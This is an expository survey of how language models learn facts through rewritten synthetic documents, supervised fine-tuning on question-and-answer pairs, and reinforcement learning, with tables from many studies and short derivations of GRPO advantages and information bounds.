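A rewritten document that keeps to its source contains no new information about the world, so why does it help? Yang and colleagues offer a mathematical model in which the learner only memorises. The source states relations between some pairs of entities, and the learner knows exactly the pairs that the text states. Each synthetic document takes a random pair. If a chain of stated relations connects the two, the document writes out their relation. After $t$ documents, the share of pairs the learner knows is roughly

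$$\mathrm{Acc}(t)\approx p + C\Big(1-\sum_{k}\mu(k)\,(1-a_k)^{t}\Big),$$

where $p$ is the share that the source states and $C$ depends on how many further pairs such chains connect. The pairs fall into classes: $\mu(k)$ is the share in class $k$, and $a_k$ is the chance that one document adds a given pair of that class. Accuracy rises quickly at first, slows down, and levels off at $p+C$, when the text contains everything that follows from the source. In this account the writer makes all the inferences and the learner makes none. The formula fits the measured scores up to 455 million tokens, although many smooth curves with several adjustable constants would do so.

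Experiments that change the text are better evidence, and most of them support the same conclusion. When Coda-Forno and colleagues removed the one prediction that the question required, reversal accuracy fell to zero. Lampinen and colleagues found that adding written inferences to the training data produced the generalisation that fine-tuning had lacked. Tang and colleagues trained on the output of one prompt at a time, using 22 million tokens for each. On SQuAD, the prompt for implications gave the best result (85.5 per cent) and the prompt for key concepts the worst (79.0). Paraphrases, which add no inferences, also did well on SQuAD, where each answer is a phrase from the passage, but did poorly on QuALITY, where questions require combining information from a long text.

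Which model writes the training text also matters. After training on 27 million tokens of questions and answers, Llama 3 8B scored 53.0 per cent on QuALITY when GPT-4 Turbo had written them and 47.5 per cent when a weaker model had. Part of the gain may therefore come from learning a stronger model's interpretation of the text. This can't explain the SQuAD result, because Qwen2.5-7B wrote its own training text.

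Models can sometimes generalise beyond what the text contains. EntiGraph generates text about one article at a time, yet a model trained on that text could compare an author's views on dentistry with his views on the film *Fight Club*, and it did well on MultiHop-RAG. But the comparison is a single example, and models without this training already answered most of the MultiHop-RAG questions. Allen-Zhu and Li provide clearer evidence. When they gave some people many varied biographies and others only one, accuracy rose substantially for the second group too. The varied biographies had apparently taught the model to attach details to names, even for people with only one biography. Models did not learn to reverse facts in the same way. Berglund and colleagues included some facts in both orders, as does the invented-word benchmark from *Latent learning*, but models trained by next-token prediction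 still failed to reverse the facts they had seen in only one order.

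## Facts learned from question-and-answer pairs

A developer can also turn a document into questions and answers and train on those. In SFT on the question "In what year did Aurelius Vance become director of the Pacific Marine Research Institute?", only the tokens of the answer, "2008", count towards the loss. In a biography, many other details may come before the year, and a model can come to depend on them, as Allen-Zhu and Li's model did. The question gives only the name, the institute and the relation between them, so to lower the loss the model has to learn to produce the year from these, as it will have to when a user asks.

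This narrowness is also a drawback, because the pair gives the model no practice in naming the director when asked who took over in 2008, or in using the year as a step in a calculation.

### Training format and test format

Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025), in *From Style to Facts*, measured how much a model's use of a fact depends on the form in which it learned that fact. They fine-tuned nearly 700 versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 on facts about real and invented entities. The training text took one of five forms: question-and-answer pairs, those pairs within a longer conversation, questions addressed to the entity, Wikipedia-style articles, or problems whose worked solutions used the fact in an intermediate step. Each form had about 200,000 characters of text per entity. They kept only test questions that a model answered correctly in all five attempts when the information was in its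 prompt.

Accuracy was generally highest when the test had the same form as the training text, with one exception. Models trained on question-and-answer pairs filled gaps in Wikipedia-style articles better than models trained on such articles. The article-trained models did especially badly on direct questions. The amount of information could not explain this, because Zhao and colleagues held it constant. Misleading cues would explain it, since the articles put many facts about the same entity into a few sentences.

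Models trained on question-and-answer pairs did poorly on reasoning problems. Models trained on worked solutions did best on these problems, though still not well, and did worse on direct questions. Numbers were harder to learn than categories. Models usually gave a wrong number of about the right size, such as 912 donors instead of 578.

These training sets were small, typically tens of thousands of tokens per entity. With millions of tokens of rewritten text, as the previous section described, question-and-answer pairs still worked better than plain paraphrases but worse than more varied rewriting.

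### Documents, questions and retrieval compared

*Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (Ovadia, Brief and colleagues, 2023) compared training on documents with retrieving relevant passages into the prompt. Retrieval did better, both on facts from pretraining and on new ones. Document training improved when the text stated each fact in many ways. The study included no models trained on question-and-answer pairs, so it can't show whether SFT is also worse than retrieval.

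Mecklenburg, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting New Knowledge into Large Language Models via Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained GPT-4 on question-and-answer pairs about recent sporting events. Simply generating more training text raised accuracy but covered the facts unevenly. Generating pairs for each fact in turn gave more even coverage. Coverage matters more with question-and-answer pairs than with documents, because a fact that no answer mentions contributes nothing to the loss.

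Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, compared all three approaches. They collected Wikipedia descriptions of events in 2024, after their models' training data ended. Two language models then used these descriptions to write more than 10,000 four-option questions that required combining several pieces of information. The table gives accuracy in per cent, where guessing would score 25.

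| Model | Before training | Trained on documents | Retrieval | Trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 27.6 | 32.0 | 65.4 | 81.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 27.8 | 32.9 | 67.2 | 83.2 |
| Llama 2 7B, instruction-tuned | 32.6 | 39.2 | 75.3 | 88.4 |

SFT has a large lead, but the comparison favours it in several ways. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the training questions and GPT-4 wrote the test questions, but both worked from the same 200-token chunks of text, so many test questions may closely resemble a training question. The SFT models also had a new output layer trained to pick one of the options, while the researchers scored the other models by the probability they gave to each option's letter. The document-trained models may have missed much of the text, because the researchers split the articles into 1,000-token chunks but the shared training settings cut sequences off at 300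 tokens.

The same paper includes a school science test with eight options per question. SFT raised Mistral's accuracy on the physics questions from 35.4 to 80.6 per cent, nearly as large a gain as on the 2024 events. Pretraining probably covered most of that science, which suggests that much of the gain came from learning to handle the questions. The same may be true of the gain on new events. The study had no control group trained on questions about other events, which would have shown how much of that gain came from learning to handle the questions.

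Multiple-choice questions are also an easier test of a new fact. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on paraphrased statements of invented facts, such as the cure for an invented disease. They tested whether a model could produce the answer and whether it could tell a right answer from a wrong one. Every model learned to recognise the answer first, and for a time some recognised answers well above chance while producing almost none. When the researchers then changed an answer and trained the models on the new version, the models produced the new answer but accepted both the old and new answers as correct.

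### Questions before documents

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners*, found that training on questions before new documents works better than the usual order of documents first. They used Wikipedia articles about 2023, which Llama 2 had mostly not seen, and tested the model on 256 articles about films. For practice, the model trained on another 1,720 film articles with about five questions each. It never trained on the test questions, so it could learn the details of the test films only from their articles. The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly matched the correct ones.

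| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 | 17.2 |
| New documents only | 27.6 | 41.7 |
| All documents, then practice questions | 30.3 | 46.4 |
| Everything mixed together | 39.4 | 57.1 |
| Practice questions, then new documents | 28.6 | 49.7 |
| Practice questions with their documents, then new documents | 45.4 | 62.7 |
| None, but with the new document in the prompt | 72.2 | 78.2 |

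Jiang and colleagues found that training on new documents alone brought the loss on those documents close to its minimum, but the smaller model still answered only 27.6 per cent of the questions correctly. The best version of their remedy, pre-instruction-tuning, raised this to 48.1 per cent. It trains the model first on practice questions, then on those questions together with their documents, and finally on the new documents.

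The researchers ran several controls to narrow down the cause. Training on the other film articles without their questions gave 26.9 per cent accuracy, so more documents did not help. Mixing the new documents into the final round of questions, to stop the model from forgetting them, did not help the usual method either, which scored 30.2 per cent. The researchers also repeated each practice article and its questions three times in a row. Accuracy was 38.2 per cent when the questions came before the article and 27.2 per cent when they came after it. When they instead cycled through all the material three times, the gap was smaller, with scores of 45.9 and 43.2 per cent. This is unsurprising, because questions that follow an article in one cycle precede it in the next.

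The order effect suggests that practice questions also change what the model stores when it later reads a document, because it should make little difference whether they come before or after the new documents if SFT only teaches the model how to phrase answers. For example, after answering questions about who edited other films, the model may learn to connect an editor's name to the film's title, even if the sentence says only "Editing was handled by". The effect carried over to other material. After practice on articles about subjects other than film, the smaller model scored 36.9 per cent on the film questions, against 23.6 for the usual order. On invented biographies like Allen-Zhu and Li's, it scored 58.1 per cent, against 29.6 for training on the biographies alone.

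### What learning unknown facts does to known ones

Question-and-answer training can also damage what a model already knows. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) asked a model each question many times, varying the worked examples in the prompt. They sorted the facts into four groups, from "highly known", which the model always got right, to "unknown", which it never did. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets with different shares of unknown facts.

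The model fitted the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When training stopped early, the model had learned few of the unknown facts, and they did little harm. After 50 passes over the data, it had learned them, and its accuracy on other questions had fallen roughly in proportion to how many it had learned. Accuracy fell even on kinds of relation absent from the training set. Training the model to answer "I don't know" to questions about unknown facts reduced the damage.

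Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced the effect in newer models and looked for its cause. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, then tested it on other facts it had known before training. Accuracy peaked at 93 per cent within two passes through the training data, while the model was learning how to answer, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unknown facts. When the training set contained only known facts, accuracy stayed near 96 per cent.

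Learning new facts may make a model less accurate on known ones because answering questions it has not learned the answers to teaches it to guess, or because it runs out of storage. Kaplan and colleagues tested both explanations by teaching a model the countries of invented places. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Both kinds were new to the model, so the damage should be similar under either explanation. After a million new facts, accuracy on known facts had fallen by 39 points with the name-like places and by no more than 4 with the identifiers. In a test with 10,000 facts and names that resembled those of real cities to four different degrees, the losses were 2.1, 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 points. The losses increased with the similarity of the model's internal representations.

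Their own explanation treats the model as a memory that links a representation of each subject to an answer. Suppose one training step teaches the answer $a$ for a new subject $j$. To a first approximation, it changes the model's score for any answer $y$ to a question about an old subject $h$ by

$$\eta\,\langle u_y,\,u_a-\bar u\rangle\,\langle k_j,\,k_h\rangle,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $k_j$ and $k_h$ are the representations of the two subjects, $u_y$ and $u_a$ are the output directions of the answers, and $\bar u$ is the average output direction under the model's current prediction. The last factor is large if the subjects have similar representations. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also pushes the model towards placing Milan in Greece. A random identifier overlaps little with Milan, so the same lesson does little harm.

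SFT can teach a model new facts with little damage to the ones it already knows. Kaplan and colleagues first trained the model on known facts for one pass and froze a copy of it. They then trained the model on all the facts, with a penalty on the KL divergence between its outputs and the copy's. Accuracy on known facts fell by about 2 points, less than without the penalty, and the model learned the unknown facts almost as well. This method uses fixed targets and no reward. RL runs often include a similar KL penalty, so if RL does less damage to known facts than plain SFT, the penalty may be the reason.

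### Training only on what the model knows

Ordinary SFT data consists mostly of longer answers, each containing many claims. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) tested whether removing the claims a model doesn't know from these answers makes the trained model more truthful. The study started with 3,468 prompts and human-written answers. A stronger model split each answer into claims and wrote five questions about each factual claim. The model to be trained, Qwen3-4B, answered every question twice. A claim counted as known if at least two of its questions received a supporting answer and no more than two received a contradicting one. About 79 per cent of the factual claims met this test. The stronger model then rewrote the answers without the unknown claims, or replaced an answer with a refusal if too little remained.

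The researchers then had the trained models write biographies of 500 people. Wikipedia supported 36.0 per cent of the claims made by the first model, trained with ordinary SFT, and 56.2 per cent of those made by the second, trained on the rewritten data. But the second model refused to write about 252 of the people, against 4 for the first, and made half as many supported claims in total. The biographies it did write had about ten supported claims each, like the first model's, but about eight unsupported ones instead of eighteen. Part of that difference is due to selection, because the second model mostly refused to write about people for whom the first had made things up.

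A more controlled experiment kept the prompts and the number of refusals in the training data the same and varied only the share of factual claims that were known.

| Known claims in training | Biographies: supported claims | Biographies: refusals out of 500 | Other entities: supported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51.8% | 214 | 84.7% |
| 50% | 39.5% | 13 | 78.7% |
| 0% | 39.1% | 4 | 79.0% |

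This experiment confirms that unknown facts in SFT data lead to more false statements. However, reducing the share of known claims from half to none made almost no difference, whereas Gekhman and colleagues found a roughly linear effect. The experiment also counted all false claims, including those about people the model never knew, while both Gekhman and colleagues and Kaplan and colleagues measured errors on facts the model had known.

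The refusals suggest that guessing does matter for unfamiliar subjects, although Kaplan and colleagues' experiment gave evidence against it as a cause of forgetting. Each of the three training sets contained 302 refusals, but only the model trained entirely on known claims refused often. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites earlier work in which fine-tuned models' responses to unfamiliar questions resembled the responses to such questions in their training data. If those training responses are sometimes refusals and sometimes confident claims, the model has no consistent pattern to learn.

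Becker and colleagues also trained the model on its own answers, without removing any claims. This did no better than ordinary SFT, with 34.0 per cent of claims supported in the biographies. Training a model on its own text is therefore not enough to make it more truthful, because some of that text is false.

They also tested the published versions of another model, OLMo 3 7B, after each stage of post-training. The supported share in biographies rose from 30.7 per cent after SFT to 45.7 after preference tuning and 51.8 after RL with verifiable rewards, while refusals rose from 9 to 200 and then 229. On the other entities, where refusals stayed rare, the supported share barely changed, from 77.9 to 78.5 per cent. As with the rewritten SFT data, much of the improvement came with more frequent refusals.

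### Whether SFT adds facts or only expresses them

Gekhman and colleagues concluded that models acquire most of their factual knowledge in pretraining and that fine-tuning teaches them to use it more efficiently. Model providers have similarly recommended fine-tuning for style and tone rather than facts. In an experiment by Zhao and colleagues that supports this advice, Gemini 1.5 Pro learned ten tones of voice so well that another model matched its replies to the right tone 96 per cent of the time. But after 40 passes over 259 Wikipedia articles about events in 2024, Gemini correctly answered only 11 per cent of questions about them.

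Learning how to answer questions and learning facts also seem to depend on different parts of the network. When Kaplan and colleagues updated only the attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, the model learned the question format but only 1 per cent of the unknown facts. Updating only the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, taught it 94 per cent of them. This casts further doubt on the multi-hop comparison. Yang, Song and colleagues updated only parts of the attention layers, so their SFT models may have learned the question format but few facts about 2024.

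But SFT can store new facts. When all layers were trained, Kaplan and colleagues' model learned about 95 per cent of 8,000 unknown facts and all of the million invented ones. Zhao and colleagues argue that the contrast between tone and facts reflects other differences between the two tasks. A tone of voice carries about five bits of information, while the articles contained hundreds of facts, and the training on tone had the same form as the test. When the researchers controlled for such differences, models learned facts about real people and things roughly as well as facts about a character they were to play. However, accuracy fell as the number of facts rose from 20 to 4,000, even with proportionally more training text.

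The high scores for stored facts come from tests that repeat the training questions, so they show memorisation but are only weak evidence that the models can use the facts. Zhao and colleagues' models were generally poor at using a new fact in a chain of reasoning, even when they could state it when asked directly.

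## What reward alone does for facts

In RL, unlike in SFT, a model has to produce the right answer itself before a reward can reinforce it. The effect of RL on a fact therefore depends on how often the model already states that fact. A model occasionally states a fact that it holds but seldom recalls, and almost never states one that is absent from its weights.

### Facts the model never says

Suppose a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, and a share $q$ of the rollouts in a GRPO group is right. The mean reward is then $q$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, so the advantages are

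$$A_{\text{right}}=\frac{1-q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-q}{q}},\qquad A_{\text{wrong}}=\frac{0-q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}=-\sqrt{\frac{q}{1-q}}.$$

For one right rollout in eight, this gives $\sqrt{7}$, or about 2.65, and $-1/\sqrt{7}$, or about −0.38.

If all eight answers are wrong, the numerator and the standard deviation are both zero. Programs add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. A KL penalty would still change the weights, but only by pulling the model back towards its starting point.

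Learning can begin once the model produces a single right answer. If each rollout is right with probability $p$, a group of $G$ rollouts contains at least one right answer with probability $1-(1-p)^G$. For eight rollouts, this is about 7.7 per cent when $p$ is 0.01 and 0.8 per cent when $p$ is 0.001. When $p$ is one in a million, it takes an average of 125,000 groups to produce one right answer.

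Averaging over all the answers the model might give allows a direct comparison with SFT. For a question with a single right answer $y^{\star}$, the expected reward is simply the probability of that answer, and its gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta P_\theta(y^{\star}\mid x)=P_\theta(y^{\star}\mid x)\,\nabla_\theta\log P_\theta(y^{\star}\mid x).$$

SFT moves the weights along $\nabla_\theta\log P_\theta(y^{\star}\mid x)$. On average, plain RL pushes them in the same direction, but its push is multiplied by the probability that the model already assigns to the answer. For rare answers in groups of eight, GRPO's division by the standard deviation makes the push about 2.65 times stronger, but at a probability of 0.001 it is still only about 0.3 per cent of SFT's.

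Some RL methods try to get round this problem by rewarding partial progress or encouraging varied answers. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested three of them, along with the GRPO variant Dr. GRPO, on a task that a small Qwen model never solved. The model had to find a path from the centre of a star-shaped network to the end of one of ten branches, each ten nodes long. All four methods solved an easier network with three short branches, where the model started with a success rate of about 20 per cent, but none solved the hard one. One of the methods, VinePPO, gives credit to individual reasoning steps that make later success more likely, so when every continuation fails, no step earns credit.

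When half of the training examples were easier networks with five branches of five nodes, the model trained with Dr. GRPO learned to solve the hard networks as well. Networks with two branches of five nodes didn't help, because the model learned to try only two branches. Networks with five branches of two nodes didn't help either, because the model could solve them by look-up. So easier examples help only if the model can learn from them the procedure for solving the hard ones. There is no such procedure for working out an arbitrary fact, such as the year Aurelius Vance took over his institute.

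### How much information a reward carries

Information theory gives another way to compare the two methods. A target answer to which the model gives probability $p$ carries $-\log_2 p$ bits. A right-or-wrong reward for one sampled answer carries at most

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits, which reaches its maximum of 1 when the model is right half of the time. Suppose a model knows nothing about a person's birthday and guesses evenly among 365 dates. The correct date carries 8.5 bits. The reward for one guess carries 0.027 bits, because the guess is nearly always wrong and finding this out rules out only one date. One target answer is worth about 310 such rewards.

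*LoRA Without Regret*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, applies this argument to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. In its experiments, the smallest LoRA adapters matched full training when learning mathematics by RL, but in supervised training small adapters fell behind once the data exceeded their capacity. The RL run used about 10,000 problems with 32 answers each, which gives at most 320,000 bits at one bit per answer. The smallest adapter for Llama 3.1 8B has 3 million weights to store them in.

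In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on school mathematics problems while changing only 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes. RL raised accuracy from 76 to 91 per cent, and SFT raised it to 83. With 120 numbers, RL reached 95 per cent and SFT 84. Some of the gain may have come from the format of the answers, since the untrained model scores 88.2 per cent elsewhere in the paper. But 26 bytes is 208 bits, enough to store about 24 birthdays, so nearly everything the model needed for these problems must already have been in its weights.

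SFT needs more capacity than RL to learn the same skill because, as Morris and colleagues point out, its loss counts every token of a worked solution, including wording and layout that are not part of the method. In RL, features unrelated to the reward appear in good and bad rollouts alike, so their effects cancel out over many samples. RL's advantage largely disappears for a short factual answer such as "2008", because almost all of the answer's information is what the developer wants the model to learn.

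*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) gives a reason to be careful with such counts: if bits per token determined efficiency, SFT on the rollouts from an RL run should be many times more efficient than RL itself, and it isn't. Most of the bits in a long chain of thought probably concern choices between equally good wordings. The objection has less force for facts, again because so little of the answer is wording.

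A reward can nevertheless teach an arbitrary fact by trial and error. A blog post, *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL*, describes 60 training runs in which a model had to memorise a random number between 1 and $N$. The training needed grew in proportion to $N$ when the model received only a right-or-wrong reward, but did not grow with $N$ when the number was given as a target. If a model has to learn which year in the past forty a director was appointed, a few groups of rollouts will probably include the right answer. The name of his deputy is one of millions, so the model may never guess it.

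### Facts the model seldom says

A model recalls many facts only occasionally. Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, tested whether RL makes these facts easier to recall. They trained three models with 7 to 8 billion weights on closed-book questions and had them answer with a single name or phrase, without a chain of thought. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, compared each answer with the reference and gave a reward of 1 or 0. GRPO used five rollouts per question in each of eight passes through the data.

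The test questions had to concern different facts from the training questions, or the models could have memorised the answers. The researchers searched for pairs of similar questions and had Qwen2.5-72B decide whether both concerned the same fact. This removed 310 of the 3,610 test questions in Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. Two questions about the same person could both stay if they concerned different facts.

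The experiment compared RL with three other methods. SFT trained on the reference answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, paired the reference answer with the model's most common wrong answer. Rejection fine-tuning repeatedly sampled five answers from the current model, kept a correct one if there was any, and trained on it with the ordinary SFT loss. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and NQ stands for Natural Questions.

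| Method | NQ, Llama 3.1 8B | NQ, OLMo 2 7B | NQ, Qwen2.5-7B | TriviaQA, Llama | PopQA, Llama | SimpleQA, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30.15 | 22.79 | 21.42 | 63.54 | 23.52 | 5.43 |
| SFT | 29.45 | 25.39 | 23.67 | 62.35 | 29.52 | 5.43 |
| DPO | 30.48 | 23.06 | 22.94 | 64.40 | 24.49 | 5.11 |
| Rejection fine-tuning | 36.70 | 25.33 | 27.03 | 65.21 | 27.75 | 5.52 |
| RL | 46.39 | 36.91 | 34.12 | 69.89 | 31.44 | 4.74 |

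On Natural Questions, RL raised Llama's accuracy from 30.15 to 46.39 per cent, while SFT lowered it slightly, to 29.45. SFT quickly fitted the training questions but barely improved answers to new ones. PPO, an older RL algorithm, did about as well as GRPO. RL's gain was about as large in bigger models, with Qwen2.5-72B rising from 34.64 to 49.61 per cent. Sampling 32 answers from a model without RL training and taking the most common one hardly helped, and asking for a chain of thought helped less than RL.

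On PopQA, a set of questions mostly about obscure people and things, RL's lead over SFT shrank to just 1.9 points for Llama, 1.7 for OLMo and 0.2 for Qwen. PopQA repeatedly asks about the same few kinds of relation, so SFT may have taught the models what sort of answer each kind requires. SFT was also at a disadvantage because it trained on every reference answer, including those the model didn't know. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues found that learning unknown facts this way damages recall of known ones. RL and rejection fine-tuning learn only from answers the model can produce. Restricting SFT to facts the model could produce would have shown how much of the gap this explains.

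The gains carried over from one dataset to another. For example, a model trained on TriviaQA also improved on Natural Questions, even after the researchers removed facts common to both. The only exceptions involved SimpleQA, a set of deliberately difficult questions. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (Ma and Hewitt, 2026) reports similar transfer in a model that was rewarded for correct answers to TriviaQA questions and allowed to reason before answering. The model did better on several other closed-book tests, although its written reasoning had not improved in any way a human reader could see.

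The same large model gave the rewards and marked the tests, so the trained models could have learned to write the kind of answer it tends to accept. Yang, Zang and colleagues had people mark 100 answers from before RL and 100 from after it. The large model accepted no answer that the people rejected, but it rejected some that they accepted, 11 from before RL and 5 from after. The number of right answers rose from 56 to 64 by the human marking and from 45 to 59 by the model's. Part of the measured gain may therefore come from answers in a form that the model recognises more easily, though 200 answers are too few to estimate how much.

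The form of the reward also mattered a great deal. When the reward required an exact match with the reference answer, RL raised Llama only to 32.12 per cent on Natural Questions. Yang, Zang and colleagues attribute this to rewards becoming too rare, because correct answers that were worded differently earned nothing.

### Which answers RL brings up

Yang, Zang and colleagues investigated which facts RL had made available by looking at test questions that the untrained models got wrong under greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step. They sampled 128 answers to each question from the untrained model and counted the correct ones. The RL-trained model correctly answered about 52 per cent of the questions for which 9 to 16 of the 128 samples were correct, and about 84 per cent of those for which at least 65 were correct. It also correctly answered between 6 and 13 per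 cent of the questions for which no sample was correct, although these questions were not in the training data.

They also used pass@k, the share of questions for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. After RL, the models did as well with one or two samples as they had with 16 or 32 before it. The gap between the models before and after RL narrowed as $k$ grew, and with 256 samples the scores before RL came close to those after. RL had mostly made the models' occasional right answers more frequent.

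Training on questions that the model never answered correctly in 128 attempts produced the largest gain of the subsets tested. One might have expected more from questions that a model answers correctly about half of the time, because their groups contain both right and wrong answers. The researchers sorted the training questions by the same count out of 128 and trained separate models on equally large subsets. Questions with no correct answers made up about 18 per cent of the data, but training on them alone gave about 83 per cent of the gain from the full dataset. Questions with 3 to 64 correct answers gave 70 per cent, and those with 65 or more gave 31 per cent. These figures come from separate training runs, so they don't add up to 100. Training on the first two kinds together gave the full gain.

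This result can be consistent with the zero-advantage argument, under which a model learns nothing from a question if all its sampled answers are wrong. A model can fail 128 times and still have a small chance of success. If it answers a question correctly 0.5 per cent of the time, there is a 53 per cent chance that all 128 samples will be wrong. Training then draws another 40 rollouts per question, with an 18 per cent chance of at least one success. Among 1,800 such questions, more than 300 would earn a reward at some point, and each success makes the next one more likely. The average reward on these questions did start near zero and rise steadily.

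GRPO also gives rare successes more weight. In a group of five answers, a single right answer has an advantage of 2, while four right answers have an advantage of 0.5 each. The model learns little from questions it nearly always answers correctly.

On SimpleQA, the untrained models scored between 3.6 and 5.4 per cent, and no training method made much difference. Yang, Zang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of rewards during training. That can't be the whole reason, because models trained on the other datasets received plenty of rewards and still did no better on SimpleQA. Most of its facts are probably missing from models of this size, or are so hard to recall that training on other questions doesn't help.

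### Knowledge stored in a hierarchy

Some knowledge is organised in a hierarchy that a model can follow to reach a fact. In a standard list of medical procedures, for example, code 57.95 means replacing a urinary catheter, and it belongs to the group of bladder operations numbered 57.0 to 57.99. In *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025) compared ordinary instruction-tuned models with related reasoning models, which were trained with RL to write out a long chain of thought. They asked both kinds of model what medical codes mean, first directly and then with an instruction to work down the hierarchy. The table gives the percentage of multiple-choice questions answered correctly, taking the most common of three answers.

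| Models (ordinary / reasoning) | Direct question, ordinary | Direct question, reasoning | Told to use the hierarchy, ordinary | Told to use the hierarchy, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, both versions | 33.8 | 40.0 | 40.6 | 42.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 / R1 | 54.1 | 77.8 | 71.7 | 79.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, both versions | 52.6 | 79.4 | 78.5 | 77.4 |
| Kimi-K2.5, both versions | 69.9 | 90.5 | 87.5 | 91.1 |

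The instruction reduced DeepSeek-R1's lead over V3 from 23.7 to 7.5 points. A prompt can't add the meaning of a code to a model's weights, so the ordinary models must already have held much of this information. The reasoning models hardly benefited from the instruction, presumably because they were already working through the hierarchy. But the training of these published models differed in many ways, so the comparison can't show that RL caused the difference.

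The reasoning models' advantage also depended on how much of the hierarchy a question involved. Zhang and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V3 and R1 pairs of patent codes, asked for the closest category containing both, and scored how well each model reproduced the path to it. V3 did better on two-step paths (0.865 against 0.725), but R1 was ahead from four steps on. Each length had only 20 questions, so the trend is more informative than any single score.

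A controlled experiment in the same paper isolates the effect of RL better. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 731 PopQA questions that it had got wrong three times out of three. The subject and answer of each question never appeared close together in a large public text collection, so the model had probably never seen these facts. The test had 208 questions that the model had also got wrong three times, but whose subject and answer often appeared together in the collection. The two sets covered different kinds of relation. After RL, the model answered 10.1 per cent of the test questions correctly, against 0.96 per cent after SFT on the same training questions. RL on one set of facts therefore improved recall of unrelated facts.

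The effect is small in absolute terms, at 21 questions against 2. Choosing only questions that the model had failed three times also guarantees a starting score of zero, though some of those failures would have been bad luck. Any response that contained an accepted answer earned the reward, which could encourage a model to name several candidates.

Zhang and colleagues then varied the training method to see what caused the gain.

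| Training on the 731 questions | Test questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| SFT on the reference answers | 0.96% |
| Rejection fine-tuning, answers sampled once | 2.40% |
| Rejection fine-tuning, new answers for every batch | 9.62% |
| GRPO, answers sampled once | 3.37% |
| GRPO, new answers in each pass through the data | 7.69% |
| GRPO, new answers before every update | 10.1% |

GRPO and rejection fine-tuning differed by only one question in 208 when both used freshly sampled answers. Yang, Zang and colleagues had found a larger lead for RL, which they credited to its learning from the wrong answers that rejection fine-tuning discards. Their rejection fine-tuning sampled new answers only once per pass through the data, so older samples may explain part of that lead. But their test sets were far larger, and the gap of nearly ten points for Llama on Natural Questions is too big to dismiss.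 Both studies indicate that training on the model's own recent answers helps, but their results differ on whether penalising wrong ones adds much.

Models trained to copy a stronger model's reasoning did less well. On direct questions about medical codes, a version of Qwen2.5-32B trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning scored 37.5 per cent, about the same as the ordinary version (37.9) and below the reasoning version (48.2). In four fifths of the 40 wrong responses that Zhang and colleagues read, the model used self-correcting phrases such as "wait" but kept its first guess.

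The codes in these tests come from public lists, which models have probably read many times. Assigning codes to hospital records is a different task, and SFT accounts for more of the improvement there. In *Can Post-Training Turn LLMs into Good Medical Coders?* (2026), SFT raised Qwen3-4B's score on the 50 most common codes from 18.2 to 72.6 out of 100. GRPO then raised scores further, mainly when the model had to choose from the full list of codes. Some of the improvement from SFT came from better formatting, as untrained models often invented codes or put them in the wrong place.

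*Reinforcement Learning for Out-of-Distribution Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) used billing codes that depend on private patient records, which models can hardly have seen in pretraining. The score after RL rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of SFT examples used beforehand, so each doubling added about the same amount. The study suggests that more SFT data may be a better use of resources than more RL. By the argument above, SFT had to make correct answers common enough for RL to reward them.

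### Recognising a fact before recalling it

A reward can only reinforce an answer that the model produces, but a model may recognise an answer that it can't produce. Davidson and colleagues found that models learn to recognise new facts before they can recall them. When the researchers continued training on unrelated facts, recall collapsed, while recognition declined slowly and levelled off. A model that once stated a fact reliably can therefore go back to only recognising it.

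Davidson and colleagues found the same gap in GPT-5.4, using facts that vary in how widely they are reported. When they asked for the final scores of basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 was right half of the time. When they proposed a score instead, it accepted correct scores 80 per cent of the time and rejected wrong ones 88 per cent of the time. For closing values of the S&P 500 share index, which are reported much more widely, both recall and recognition reached a high level for earlier years than they did for basketball. For winning lottery numbers, recall never reached the level of recognition.

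Recognition needs less information, however. To reject a wrong score, a model may only need to know which team won, or roughly how many points it scored. Another of their tests suggests that models do rely on such partial knowledge. Models had to judge whether a song had held a given place in the American charts in a certain week. They wrongly accepted songs that had held that place a week earlier or later more often than they accepted other songs from the top ten. Recognising an answer is therefore weaker evidence that a model has stored the exact fact.

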